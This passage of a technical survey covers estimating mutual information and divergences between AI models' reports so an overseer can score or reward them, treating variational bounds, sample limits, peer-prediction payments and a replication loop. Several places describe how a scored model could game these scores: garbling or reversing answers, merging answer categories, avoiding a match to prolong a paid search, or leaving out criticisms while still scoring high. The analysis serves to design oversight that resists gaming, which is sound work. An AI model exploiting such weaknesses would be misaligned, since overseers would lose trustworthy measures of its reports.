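To rank them, an overseer has to measure each score to within about 0.0005, for which Hoeffding's inequality suggests about 15 million pairs of each kind. But the inequality allows for the worst case, in which the critic is right about half the time. Michel and Näf instead use the standard error

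√(TPR·(1 − TPR)/N + TNR·(1 − TNR)/N),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. This is much smaller when both rates are close to 1, though bounds based on it are only approximately valid, and unreliable when the critic makes just a handful of errors.

The best critic here labels a pair "matched" when its two answers are identical. It errs only when different sources have the same answer, which occurs in one in 1,000 shuffled pairs for one system and one in a million for the other. Separating the two scores by two standard errors takes about 4,000 shuffled pairs for each system. In general, telling a system with I nats from a much more informative one takes about 4·e^I shuffled pairs. Ranking highly informative systems by total variation therefore requires exponentially many samples, as certifying Shannon information does. Comparing every report with every other reduces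 the number of sources needed to roughly e^(I/2), which is still exponential.

An imperfect critic makes the ranking much harder. If it misses 2% of identical answers and wrongly matches 1% of different ones for both systems, telling the systems apart takes about 255,000 pairs of each kind per system. If the miss rate rises to 2.2% for the more informative system alone, that system gets the lower score, and more pairs make the overseer more confident in the wrong order.

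In practice, few scores have been this close to the limit. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, scored about 30 differently prompted versions of a language model on summaries, translations and peer reviews. Single-item scores averaged 0.18, and only 2–3% were at 1 or −1.

Robertson also found that these scores are roughly additive, meaning a version's score on an item is close to the version's general ability minus the item's difficulty. With this model, a third of the scores were enough to rank the versions almost as the full data did, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Converting the scores to log-odds, as is usual in test theory, stretches the ends of the scale and made the typical departure from additivity three to seven times larger. The smaller set of scores reproduces only the critic's own ranking, and for peer reviews that ranking separated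 faithful from problematic reviewers only modestly better than chance.

Total variation also gives little weight to rare distinctions. The TV information between a report and an exact copy of itself is the probability that two independent draws of the report differ, known as its Gini impurity. By the data processing inequality, no other report can have more TV information with it. Suppose two models raise a safety flag on one document in 1,000 and always agree about which one. The TV information between their flags is only 0.002, so a model that stopped raising the flag would lose only that much. The chi-squared information between the flags is 1, however rarely they are raised.

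### Upper bounds on open-ended outputs

A critic can show that two distributions differ, but no comparable method can show that they are close. Hore and Barber prove this for any two distributions that have no outcome with positive probability under both, which includes any two continuous distributions, even identical ones. In these cases, an upper bound on total variation that is valid with 95% confidence for every pair of distributions must equal 1 at least 95% of the time. An overseer could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise.

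Text is not continuous, but long responses rarely repeat, which has the same effect. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 long responses from each of two copies of the same model, and all 20,000 are different. The sample would look the same if the responses had been drawn at random from two files of a trillion responses each, with no response in both files. The total variation between those files is 1, and a valid upper bound has to allow for that possibility. The developer therefore cannot certify that the two copies are close, even though they are identical.

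An auditor who wants to show that two models' reports are unrelated has the same problem. Suppose the models are independent and a file holds a trillion pairs of their long reports. If no report occurs twice in the file, each report is paired with only one other, so the TV information for pairs drawn at random from the file is almost exactly 1. An auditor with a sample of 10,000 pairs cannot tell whether they came from the file or directly from the independent models.

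No estimator of total variation works well for every distribution, even if we give up the guarantee and ask only for a good estimate. *Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) cites a classical result on the error rate of the best possible classifier, which equals half of one minus the total variation when both classes are equally common. For any estimator and any sample size, there are distributions for which the average error in estimating this rate is arbitrarily close to 0.25 or higher. The corresponding error in total variation is twice as large, about 0.5, which is no better than always answering 0.5.

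Hore and Barber's solution is to add the same kind of random noise to both sets of samples and measure the total variation between the blurred distributions. Their upper and lower bounds on this quantity are valid for all distributions. But noise can only reduce total variation, so two distributions can look close after blurring and still be far apart. To use the method on text, an overseer would have to convert the responses into numbers and decide how much blurring is acceptable. The bounds also weaken when the data have many dimensions relative to the number of samples, unless the data vary in only a few of them.

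### Estimating both divergences when outcomes are limited

If the overseer knows that there are only S possible outcomes, it can estimate total variation in both directions. The simple method is to count the outcomes in n samples from each distribution and calculate the total variation between the two sets of frequencies. Its worst-case squared error is on the order of S/n. Jiao and colleagues constructed an estimator that reduces this to S/(n ln n) and proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, provided that n is at least about S/ln S and not vastly larger than S. Their estimator does not require S as an input.

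No fixed number of samples is enough to estimate KL divergence reliably in every case, even when there are only two outcomes. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) show this in *Estimation of KL Divergence* by letting P be a fair coin and comparing two candidates for Q, which give heads with probability e^(−s) and 1/(2s). For s = 10,000, heads practically never occurs under the first candidate and occurs on average once in 20,000 tosses under the second. Under either candidate, 1,000 tosses contain no heads at least 95% of the time. Yet the KL divergence of P from Q is about 4,999 nats for the first and 4.3 for the second. The total variation is nearly the same for both, at 0.5 for the first and 0.49995 for the second.

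Estimating KL therefore requires an assumption, such as that no outcome is more than u times as likely under P as under Q. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, and Bu and colleagues independently found the best possible squared error under this assumption. With m samples from P and n from Q, it is on the order of

(S/(m ln m) + S·u/(n ln n))² + (ln u)²/m + u/n,

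when the samples are numerous enough and u is at least about (ln S)². The samples from Q are the expensive ones, because an outcome that is rare under Q can contribute heavily to the divergence. The table shows roughly what this means for 1,000 possible outcomes, leaving out constant factors.

| Quantity and target error | Largest ratio P/Q | Samples from P | Samples from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.05 | no limit | 11,000 | 11,000 |
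| KL, 0.1 nats | 100 | 2,100 | 88,000 |
| KL, 0.1 nats | 10,000 | 8,500 | 6.4 million |
| KL, 0.1 nats | no limit | impossible | impossible |

The number of samples needed to estimate chi-squared divergence grows even faster with the maximum ratio, u. Han and colleagues show that, for S outcomes, the number of samples from Q must be much larger than both S·u²/ln S and u³. With 1,000 outcomes and a maximum ratio of 100, these are about 1.4 million and 1 million.

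Rare outcomes also make the KL error harder to keep small when the overseer wants to learn a whole distribution. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven and Olkhovskaia, 2025) compares this error with the squared error in total variation, both at confidence level 1 − δ. For S outcomes and n samples, the squared total variation error is on the order of (S + ln(1/δ))/n. In KL, ln(1/δ) is multiplied by ln S, so the error grows faster as the required confidence rises. The difference disappears if no outcome has a probability below about ln(S/δ)/n.

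Han and colleagues' estimator does not require u as an input, but an overseer who wants a guarantee must know u, and cannot confirm from samples that the ratio stays below a given limit. A developer can enforce a limit by design, for example by having the approved model P answer a random 1% of requests. Then no response is more than 100 times as likely under P as under the deployed mixture.

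## Choosing between variational bounds and direct estimates

Counting how often each outcome occurs does not work for long reports, because they almost never repeat. An overseer can instead use a critic to compare matched pairs with shuffled ones, or calculate mutual information from a language model's probabilities.

### Deriving the bounds

The critics in most of these methods give each pair a number T, which should be high for matched pairs and low for shuffled ones. A variational bound turns these numbers into a lower bound on the information. It works because the graph of a convex function never falls below its tangent lines. For KL divergence the function is t · ln t, and its tangent line with slope T gives

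t · ln t ≥ T · t − e^(T−1).

Averaged over shuffled pairs, the left side is the Shannon information. On the right, the factor t converts the average of T over shuffled pairs into an average over matched pairs. The information is therefore at least

(average of T over matched pairs) − (average of e^(T−1) over shuffled pairs).

This is the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan (NWJ) bound. It equals the mutual information when the critic is T = 1 + ln t, and any other critic gives a lower value.

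Adding the same constant to every T changes the NWJ bound, and the constant that makes it highest turns it into the Donsker–Varadhan (DV) bound. The DV bound is therefore at least as high as the NWJ bound for any given critic. MINE maximises the DV bound, whose second term is the logarithm of the average of e^T over shuffled pairs.

Total variation uses the function ½·|t − 1|, which lies above every line T · (t − 1) with a slope T between −½ and ½. The average of T over matched pairs minus its average over shuffled pairs is therefore a lower bound on the TV information, and it contains no exponential. If T is ½ when the critic labels a pair "matched" and −½ when it labels a pair "shuffled", this bound is the critic advantage. An estimate from 1,000 pairs of each kind has a standard deviation of at most 0.022, however much information the reports share. Its only bias is the critic regret,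 which is the TV information that the critic fails to capture.

### The variance of NWJ and DV

The two KL bounds need many samples because they contain an exponential. With the best critic, the overseer has to estimate the average of the ratio t over shuffled pairs. The true average is 1, but most of it can come from rare pairs with a very large ratio.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that with n shuffled pairs and I nats of mutual information, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least (e^I − 1)/n, even with the best critic. With that critic, the estimate includes an average of t over the n shuffled pairs, where t is a pair's probability density among matched pairs divided by its density among shuffled pairs. The variance of t over shuffled pairs is the average of t² minus 1, which equals the average of t over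 matched pairs minus 1. The average of t over matched pairs is at least e raised to the average of ln t over those pairs, which is e^I.

The same limit holds for DV only as n becomes large. The table shows the NWJ limit for 1,000 shuffled pairs, next to the corresponding limits of InfoNCE, a bound that compares each report with several candidates.

| True information (nats) | Minimum standard deviation of NWJ | Highest average InfoNCE value with 1,000 candidates | Candidates InfoNCE needs to reach the true value |
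|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 2 | at least 8 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 5 | at least 149 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 6.9 | at least 22,027 |
| 20 | about 700 | 6.9 | at least 485 million |

Repeated estimates can look nearly identical even when the estimator's standard deviation is large. Suppose two models always give the same answer, drawn from 22,026 equally likely ones, so their mutual information is 10 nats. With 1,000 shuffled pairs, there is a 96% chance that no pair matches, and the NWJ estimate with the best critic is then 11 nats. If exactly one pair matches, the estimate drops to −11 nats. The estimate averages exactly 10 nats, with a standard deviation of 4.7 nats.

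At 20 nats, about one run in 485,000 would give an estimate of around −485,000, and every other run would give 21. An overseer who repeats the calculation a hundred times to check its stability will almost certainly get 21 every time.

DV never produces such large negative values, but for a fixed critic its estimate is too high on average, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. In the 10-nat example, a critic that gives 10 to pairs that agree and −5 to all others has a true DV value of 9.99, but in 96% of samples no shuffled pair agrees, and the estimate is 15. Belghazi and colleagues reduce a related bias during MINE's training by keeping a running average of e^T across batches. This makes the training steps more accurate but does not supply the rare pairs missing from the sample.

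### The InfoNCE cap

InfoNCE, also known as contrastive predictive coding, gives the critic one report and K candidates, of which exactly one is the true match. The score is

ln(e^T for the match ÷ average of e^T over all K candidates),

averaged over many reports. The match is itself one of the K candidates, so the average in the denominator is at least 1/K of the numerator. The score therefore cannot exceed ln K. With 128 candidates, a common batch size, the cap is 4.85 nats.

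InfoNCE has low variance, and its true average never exceeds the Shannon mutual information, so an overseer can use it to compute a lower bound on that information at a chosen confidence level. Suppose a fixed critic outputs values between −5 and 5, so each batch of 128 pairs scores between −10 and 4.85. With 1,000 independent batches, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower confidence bound about 0.6 nats below the average score.

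Raising the cap takes a lot of computation. A cap of 10 nats requires about 22,000 candidates, and comparing every report in such a batch with every other takes 485 million critic evaluations. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) presents a range of bounds between InfoNCE and NWJ that trade bias against variance. These help only moderately when the information is large. In a test by McAllester and Stratos with 18.4 nats of true information, a mixture of InfoNCE and NWJ gave an estimate of 8.2 nats.

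The cap also affects what a critic learns. Ozair and colleagues found that representations trained this way capture only a few of the factors that two images share, because a few are enough to identify the match. If a critic can match two paper reviews among 128 candidates by topic alone, the score is already close to its maximum. A model that left out everything it found wrong with the paper would score almost as high.

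### What clipping buys and costs

Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, limits the influence of rare pairs. It uses the DV formula but restricts e^T to the range from e^(−τ) to e^τ in the average over shuffled pairs:

(average of T over matched pairs) − ln(average of clipped e^T over shuffled pairs).

With τ = 5, 1,000 shuffled pairs and the best critic, the standard deviation of the clipped average is at most 0.38, however large the true mutual information is. For an arbitrary critic, the variance is at most (e^τ − e^(−τ))²/(4n), which allows a standard deviation of up to 2.3 with the same τ and number of pairs. Song and Ermon print this general limit without the square.

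Clipping can also push the estimate above the true information. In the example with 10 nats, the best critic assigns a ratio of 22,026 to pairs that agree, and clipping reduces this to 148. The average over shuffled pairs then falls from 1 to 0.013. SMILE subtracts the logarithm of this average, so it gives 14.3 nats even with unlimited data. It is therefore not a true lower bound, and Song and Ermon put "Lower-bound" in quotation marks in its full name.

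A bad critic can cause a much larger error. If T is 100 for every pair, matched or shuffled, DV correctly gives zero, but SMILE with τ = 5 gives 95 nats. Maximising the SMILE value directly would lead to critics like this, so Song and Ermon train T as an ordinary classifier of matched and shuffled pairs and apply the SMILE formula only afterwards.

*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) compared these estimators on Gaussian data. When the true mutual information was 2 bits, all had a mean squared error between 0.11 and 0.15. At 10 bits (6.9 nats), the error was about 10 million for DV, 18.4 for InfoNCE, 8.9 for NWJ and 1.7 for SMILE with τ = 5. SMILE without clipping has the same formula as DV, but its error was only 1.3. The main difference between those two is how the critic learns, so training it as a classifier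 seems to have helped more than clipping did.

### The difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos proposed estimating the information without shuffled pairs. One language model gives the probability q(x) of a report x on its own, and another gives q(x|y), its probability after reading the other report y. The estimate is

average of [ln q(x|y) − ln q(x)] over matched pairs.

This is the difference between two cross-entropies, the average number of nats that each model needs to encode a report. It has no exponential, so rare pairs can't dominate it in the same way. Suppose the gain in log-probability averages 83 nats, with a standard deviation of 40 nats across pairs. Then 10,000 pairs are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.4 nats, whereas a guaranteed lower bound of 83 nats would need far more pairs.

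The precision is that of the average, however, and the average depends on the models. A model's cross-entropy exceeds the true entropy by the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model's. The estimate therefore equals

true information + (excess of q(x)) − (average excess of q(x|y)).

If the first model has an excess loss of 20 nats per report and the second has 5, the estimate is 15 nats too high. If the second model has the larger excess loss, the estimate is too low. More samples do not show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

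Shared boilerplate can inflate the estimate. Suppose all reports follow an unusual template, which adds 50 nats to a general-purpose language model's log loss. After reading one report, the model can predict the template in the next, so even reports on different papers seem to share up to 50 nats of information, although the template carries no information about any paper. An overseer can check for this by scoring shuffled pairs, whose average score would be zero or less with perfect models.

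The estimate does become a bound if the overseer knows one of the two distributions exactly. Using the true p(x) gives a lower bound, which Song and Ermon attribute to Barber and Agakov, while using the true conditional distribution gives an upper bound. The upper bound can be practical, because an overseer with access to a model's token probabilities knows exactly how likely each report is given its source. Comparing that probability with any reasonable guess at q(x) bounds the information that the model's reports contain about their sources. If another model writes its reports independently from the same sources, the information shared between the two models' reports cannot exceed this bound.

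McAllester and Stratos tested the method on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, training every estimator for 3,000 steps with 128 new samples per step.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 nats | True value 18.41 nats | True value 106.29 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DV | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies, Gaussian model | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |
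| Difference of entropies, logistic model | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

These results are best cases, because each estimator's settings were chosen to bring its final value as close as possible to the known answer. The paper also reports that DV, MINE and NWJ were highly unstable, so the larger values in those rows are not typical.

The difference of entropies also benefited from the use of Gaussian data, which simple formulas describe well. Song and Ermon tried a related method that models the joint and marginal distributions with neural networks. It was the most accurate method on 20-dimensional Gaussian data but did poorly when they cubed one of the variables, even though cubing doesn't change the true mutual information.

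Nobody knows the true mutual information for text, but McAllester and Stratos's large estimates for related news articles and translations at least passed a basic check. For shuffled articles and translations, their method gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. True mutual information is never negative, so these values also show that the estimate can fall below the truth.

Several scores for language models use the same quantity. Qiu and colleagues reward a gain in log-probability, which is the difference of entropies computed for a single pair of answers. Xu and colleagues write the ratio t as p(y|x)/p(y), which a language model can compute, and classify existing text metrics by whether they apply this ratio to tokens, statements or whole responses.

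Even with perfect probabilities, the estimate has some sampling error because, as Foresti and colleagues point out, the log-ratio can vary greatly between pairs. Suppose 99% of documents are routine, and both models give all of them the same standard report. For each of the other 1%, both models report the same finding, which is one of a million equally likely findings. The true mutual information is 0.19 nats, and about 95% of it comes from the 1%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.06 nats, nearly a third of the true value.

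### Accuracy on high-dimensional data

In recent benchmarks, variational estimators are accurate when the reports share only a few nats and a network can find a compact description of what they share. Foresti and colleagues paired 50,000 images of handwritten digits so that the two images in each pair shared a known amount of information. When the shared information was the digit (2.3 nats), DV was off by 0.40 nats and NWJ by 1.36. When it was brightness (5 nats), their errors rose to 2.30 and 3.49, while an estimator based on diffusion models was off by 0.93. On raw colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the variational estimators failed completely.

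The same estimators were almost exact, with errors of at most 0.05 nats, once an image network had reduced each photograph to 512 numbers. With only 16 numbers per photograph, a classical method called KSG, which uses the distances between neighbouring data points and needs no training, was accurate to 0.01 nats. But the diffusion estimator, which has to model everything in the data, not just the shared part, failed numerically on the 512 numbers. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting.

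An overseer can compress reports in the same way. If the overseer fixes the compression in advance, a lower bound for the compressed reports also holds for the full ones. The difficulty is choosing a compression that keeps the relevant findings. In the photograph test, the only shared information was the class of object, which image networks are good at extracting.

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits (2.8 nats) of information, and varied the number of hidden factors behind that information. With ten factors, 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate. With 500 factors, the estimate was still far too low at about 100,000 samples, because each factor contributed only 0.008 bits.

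With ten factors and 8 bits of mutual information, InfoNCE reached its cap of 7 bits, and SMILE greatly overestimated the mutual information as the sample grew. Adding random noise to the critic's internal representations and penalising complex ones kept SMILE close to the true value from a few hundred samples onwards.

Abdelaleem and colleagues also provide a way to detect failure. The overseer splits the data into equal parts, repeating this for every number of parts from one to ten, and estimates the information in each part. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, the overseer extends the line to estimate the value for unlimited data. If the line curves, the overseer reports that the estimate has failed. On noisy images of digits that shared 3.3 bits, the method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs.

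The procedure is a diagnostic and doesn't guarantee a lower bound. It stops training when the score on held-out pairs peaks but uses the score on the training pairs, which may be too high because the critic was trained on them. An overseer who needs a lower bound should evaluate the finished critic on new pairs.

*InfoAtlas* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids fitting a new critic to each dataset. It trains a network that reads a whole dataset and produces a DV critic in 0.09 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for MINE. The network was about as accurate as the slower methods on most of eight test problems, which had between 0.18 and 1.71 nats of information. On the 1.71-nat problem, however, it estimated 1.46 nats, while MINE estimated 1.63. It accepts up to 20 dimensions. For larger inputs, it averages the information between random low-dimensional projections. This average cannot exceed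 the full information but may be much lower.

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict mutual information directly, using 625,000 synthetic datasets for which the true value was known. With 10 to 100 samples, the network's mean squared error was 3.1 on the types of distribution it had trained on, compared with 30 for KSG. On new types, the error was 8.0 for the network and 37 for KSG.

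Accuracy on such benchmarks doesn't ensure that a score behaves like mutual information. Song and Ermon propose three checks: independent variables should score zero, processing the data should not raise the score, and two independent copies of a pair should together score twice as much as one. They tested InfoNCE, MINE, SMILE and a generative method on images, and none passed all three. When much of each image was visible, the critic-based methods gave two copies about the same score as one. An overseer using such a score might give a reviewer no extra credit for reporting twice as many independent findings.

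MIST approximately passes the independence check but fails the other two, and Gritsai and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable as a training objective. Failing the data-processing check is a serious defect for an overseer, because a score's resistance to gaming depends on the property it tests.

None of these benchmarks establishes accuracy for long texts that share dozens of nats of information, so the choice depends mostly on what access the overseer has and whether the score must come with a guarantee.

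| Method | Access needed | Guarantee from a limited sample |
|---|---|---|
| DV and NWJ | Matched and shuffled pairs, numerical critic scores | Lower bound on Shannon information if T has a known range, but the number of pairs needed grows exponentially with that range |
| InfoNCE | Matched pairs in batches of K, numerical critic scores | Lower bound on Shannon information if T has a known range, never above ln K |
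| SMILE | Matched and shuffled pairs, numerical critic scores | None |
| TV critic | Matched and shuffled pairs, yes/no answers | Lower bound on TV information for any distribution |
| Difference of entropies | Matched pairs, token probabilities with and without the other report | None, unless one of the two distributions is known exactly and the log-probabilities have a known range |

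## Scores that are correct on average from a few samples

None of these methods gives an unbiased estimate of the information for every distribution. Some other scores are unbiased even when each is computed from a few reports.

### Why the average is enough

If a measure obeys the data processing inequality, a model rewarded with an unbiased estimate of it gains nothing on average by garbling its reports, whether the estimate uses four pairs of reports or four thousand. Kong's *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) uses this fact to reduce designing a practical payment scheme to finding a suitable polynomial.

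The search is for a polynomial because the average payment is always a polynomial in the entries of the joint table. With N pairs of reports, a payment rule assigns a fixed amount to each possible sequence of pairs. The average payment is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the probability of its sequence. That probability is a product of N entries of the table, so the polynomial has degree at most N. Conversely, every polynomial has an unbiased estimator. For example, to estimate p², the overseer draws twice and pays 1 only if an outcome with probability p occurs both times.

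Aznag and colleagues credit Paninski (2003) with the result that Shannon information has no such estimator, and a simple case shows why. Suppose two models always agree, and both answer yes with a small probability ε. If ε is zero, the information is zero, so a sample with no yes answers must score zero. For other values of ε, N pairs of answers contain a yes with probability at most Nε, so the average score is at most Nε times the largest possible score. The Shannon information is at least ε · ln(1/ε), which exceeds that bound when ε is small enough.

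TV information also has no estimator that is correct on average from a few samples, because for a two-by-two table it is proportional to the absolute value of a polynomial, which has a kink at zero. A fixed critic's advantage does have such an estimator, which needs only one matched pair and one shuffled pair, but garbling the answers can raise the advantage. For example, if two models usually disagree and the critic labels agreeing pairs "matched", either model can raise its score by reversing its answers.

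### Determinant mutual information

Kong solved this problem in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* by using the determinant of the joint table. For yes/no reports, this is

P(yes, yes) · P(no, no) − P(yes, no) · P(no, yes).

Determinant mutual information is the absolute value of the table's determinant, and its square is a polynomial in the table's entries. The measure is zero when the reports are independent. Garbling multiplies the table by a matrix T, which holds the probability of each answer turning into each other answer. Because the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, and the determinant of T lies between −1 and 1, garbling cannot raise the measure. In the earlier two-by-two example, the table's determinant is 0.4² − 0.1² = 0.15. If model A flips a tenth of its answers, T has determinant 0.8, and the table's determinant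 falls to 0.12.

To estimate the squared determinant for C possible answers, the overseer splits the tasks into two halves of at least C tasks each. It tallies the answers in each half, computes the determinant of each tally and multiplies the two determinants. It then divides the product by a constant that depends only on the number of tasks.

Suppose two models answer ten yes/no questions, with these tallies:

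| | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Last five | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

For five tasks and two answers, the constant for each half is 5 × 4 = 20. The estimate is (4/20) × (3/20) = 0.03. The true value is 0.0225 if the answers come from the table above.

Squaring the determinant of a single tally would give a positive average score even if people answered by flipping coins. With separate halves, the errors are independent, so the average of the two determinants' product equals the product of their averages, which is zero for unrelated reports. In Kong's example, two people mostly disagree on 11 questions, and the determinants are −6 and −4. Their product is still positive, so neither person gains by reversing their answers.

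The determinant can also rank models against a truth that the overseer never sees. Suppose at least three models give informative answers and their errors are independent given the truth. The determinant between two models is then a constant multiplied by one term for each model's relation to the truth. If the overseer adds up each model's scores against all the others, the expected difference between two models' totals is proportional to the difference in their squared determinants with the truth. Models that share misconceptions violate the independence assumption.

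Kong's guarantee assumes that a model applies the same reporting rule to every task. Aznag and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Rafael Frongillo that honest reporting remains optimal even for a participant who chooses all their answers together, as long as the other participants use a consistent rule.

### The minimum number of pairs

The determinant method needs four pairs for yes/no reports. Aznag and colleagues consider measures that are zero for independent reports and that neither side can raise by garbling. They prove that with a fixed sample of three pairs or fewer, the only such measure with an unbiased estimator is zero everywhere, so no score can work with so few pairs. For yes/no reports and four or five pairs, the squared determinant is the only option, apart from rescaling. With six pairs there are others, such as the squared determinant multiplied by a factor that is larger when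 one answer is more common than the other.

Aznag and colleagues multiply the squared determinant by 16 so that its maximum is 1, which makes the value in the example 0.36. They also improve the estimator by averaging over all possible ways to split the pairs. If the four cells of the tally contain a, b, c and d pairs, with a and d on the diagonal and k pairs in total, the score is

16 · [a(a−1)d(d−1) + b(b−1)c(c−1) − 2abcd] / [k(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)].

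No other unbiased estimator of this measure from k pairs has lower variance. Splitting the ten questions above into the first and last five gives 0.48 on this scale, while averaging over all splits gives 0.29.

With only four pairs, the formula reduces to three possible payments:

- 8/3 if two pairs fall in one cell and two in the diagonally opposite cell
- −4/3 if each cell contains one pair
- 0 otherwise

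The negative score is essential. Two models that flip coins get 8/3 with probability 12/256 and −4/3 with probability 24/256, which averages to zero. If the overseer rounded negative scores up to zero, coin-flipping would average 0.125, while always saying yes would still get zero.

In the example, the four-pair score is zero 81% of the time and has a standard deviation of 1.02, nearly three times its mean. Averaging scores from separate groups of four takes about 1,660 pairs to reach a standard error of 0.05. Applying the formula to all the pairs at once takes only about 370.

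### Letting the number of samples vary

These minimums apply only when the overseer fixes the number of pairs in advance. An overseer who instead stops as soon as the score is settled needs at most 3.75 pairs on average for the four-pair score. For example, if the first three pairs are identical, the score is certain to be zero and the overseer can skip the fourth.

Aznag and colleagues need fewer than three samples because they use a measure based on the quadratic scoring rule, which rewards a forecaster for giving accurate probabilities. It measures how much model A's report improves a forecast of model B's report. It equals the chance that B's reports on two tasks match when A's do, minus the chance that B's reports match on any two tasks. In the example, this is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. The overseer estimates it as follows.

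1. Draw two pairs. If A's reports differ or B's reports differ, stop. Pay −1 if B's reports match and 0 if they don't.
2. If both models' reports match, keep drawing pairs until A repeats its first report. If this takes K more pairs, pay K − 1.

This takes 2.68 pairs on average in the example, and the average never exceeds three. Unlike the determinant, the measure is positive whenever the reports are dependent. But it protects only against garbling by A, so B needs a separate score. If A knows what is happening in the second step, it can also avoid its first report to prolong the search and increase its payment. A slower version pays only for matches, which removes this incentive.

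A low average number of samples means little by itself, because the overseer can reduce it for any score. It could stop after one pair and pay nothing 99% of the time, and otherwise pay 100 times the score, which would leave the average payment unchanged. For the four-pair determinant score, this would reduce the average number of pairs to 1.03 but raise the standard deviation of the payment from about 1 to 11.

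### More than two possible answers

Aznag and colleagues left open the case of more than two answers. Kong's *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* settles it for any fixed number of tasks. If both models choose among n answers, a valid measure needs at least 2n tasks, and 2n are enough. Every valid measure is the squared determinant multiplied by another polynomial.

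All of these measures are therefore zero whenever the determinant is zero, even if the reports are dependent. This happens if a model never uses one of three grades, however informative the other two are, or if the table's third row is the average of the first two.

The minimum of 2n tasks is also misleadingly low. The table covers the two-halves estimator with that many tasks, applied to two models that always agree, with all answers equally likely.

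| Possible answers | Minimum tasks | Chance of a non-zero score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 6 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 7.6 million |

The score is non-zero only if every answer appears exactly once in each half. With ten answers the estimator is still unbiased, but an overseer would almost always see a score of zero.

If the models have different numbers of possible answers, no fixed number of tasks works for scoring the model with more. Suppose A rates papers from one to five and B says only yes or no. A's best possible report is B's exact answer, which uses only two of the five ratings. Kong proves that every valid polynomial measure is zero when a rating goes unused, so this perfect report scores zero. Any other report by A has the same joint distribution with B's answer as some garbling of the perfect report, so it cannot score higher.

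If garbling can also introduce new categories, as rewriting free text can, no valid polynomial measure exists. An overseer who wants to use a fixed number of samples must therefore first sort texts into a fixed set of categories.

Kong also offers a weaker scheme that needs only four tasks, however many possible answers there are. It pays an unbiased estimate of the sum of squared differences between the joint table and the table expected under independence. The overseer only has to check which reports are equal. A model cannot gain by relabelling its answers, by ignoring what it found, or by mixing the two, but it may gain by merging answers. In one example, two of A's three answers imply the same probabilities for B's answer. Merging them loses no information about B's answer but raises the expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9.

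### Rerunning one model until its answers match

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) does without the second model. Its method, the replication loop, runs the same model repeatedly to measure how much the model's report reveals about its task. The method also needs a critic to decide whether two reports count as the same.

1. Draw a task at random and get one report on it, called the anchor.
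2. Rerun the model on the same task until a report matches the anchor. Call the number of reruns s.
3. Run the model on freshly drawn tasks until a report matches the anchor. Call the number of runs f.

The score for Shannon information is H(f − 1) − H(s − 1), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. Suppose the anchor is "yes", the reruns give "no, yes" and the fresh tasks give "no, no, yes". The second rerun and the third fresh task are the first to match the anchor, so s = 2 and f = 3, and the score is H(2) − H(1) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

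In the chi-squared version, the overseer reruns the model on the original task only once. If the report doesn't match the anchor, the score is −1. If it matches, the overseer runs the search on fresh tasks, and the score is f − 1.

Both payments are unbiased, which follows from the distribution of the waiting times. Suppose each run matches with probability p. H(wait − 1) includes the term 1/j exactly when the wait exceeds j runs, which happens with probability (1 − p)^j. The average of H(wait − 1) is therefore the sum of (1 − p)^j / j over all j ≥ 1, which is the series for −ln p. If the anchor's class has probability q on its own task and p across all tasks, the Shannon payment averages −ln p + ln q = ln(q/p). The chi-squared payment averages q/p − 1, because the search happens with probability q and takes 1/p runs on average. Averaging these values over tasks and anchors gives the Shannon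 and chi-squared information between the task and the class of the report.

Comparing two runs with each other would measure a smaller quantity. If a model answers a balanced yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, its answer carries 0.37 nats of information about the truth, but answers from two independent runs share only 0.22 nats.

If the critic matches report 1 with report 2 and report 2 with report 3, it must also match report 1 with report 3. Robertson shows that this consistency condition is equivalent to giving each report a label and comparing labels. A prompted language model that judges pairs directly may violate the condition, so having it label each report separately is safer.

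### How the cost grows with the information

If the anchor's class has probability p, the Shannon search on fresh tasks takes 1/p runs on average. The anchor falls in that class with probability p, so each class contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the average. The expected number of fresh runs is therefore exactly m, the number of classes that occur. By the same argument, the expected number of reruns on the original task is the average number of classes possible on one task, which is at most m. Including the anchor run, the expected total is at most 1 + 2m.

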